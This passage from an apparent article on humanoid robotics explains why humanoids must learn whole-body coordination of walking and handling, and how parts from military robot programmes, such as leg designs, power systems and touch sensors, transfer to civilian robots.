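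A robot also can't learn how a wet bolt slips between two fingers by driving over rough ground. Humanoids must, in addition, learn to use their arms and legs together. MIT's *Humanoid Robot Roadmap*, which studies humanoids for search and rescue, describes this close link between walking and whole-body handling as unique to them. A humanoid that pulls open a heavy door has to adjust its balance as the door moves, which neither a drone nor a fixed factory arm has to learn.

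Parts developed for military robots transfer to civilian ones more easily than skills do. Leg designs from US Army research were useful to Unitree regardless of what its robots were for, and four of the five winners of the Army's humanoid contest offered power systems, touch sensors or software rather than a complete robot. A longer-lasting power supply would help a civilian humanoid work a full shift, and better fingertip sensors would be useful in almost any factory. Military funding can therefore help civilian robotics even when the army wants a very different robot, as long as the companies are free to sell the parts.
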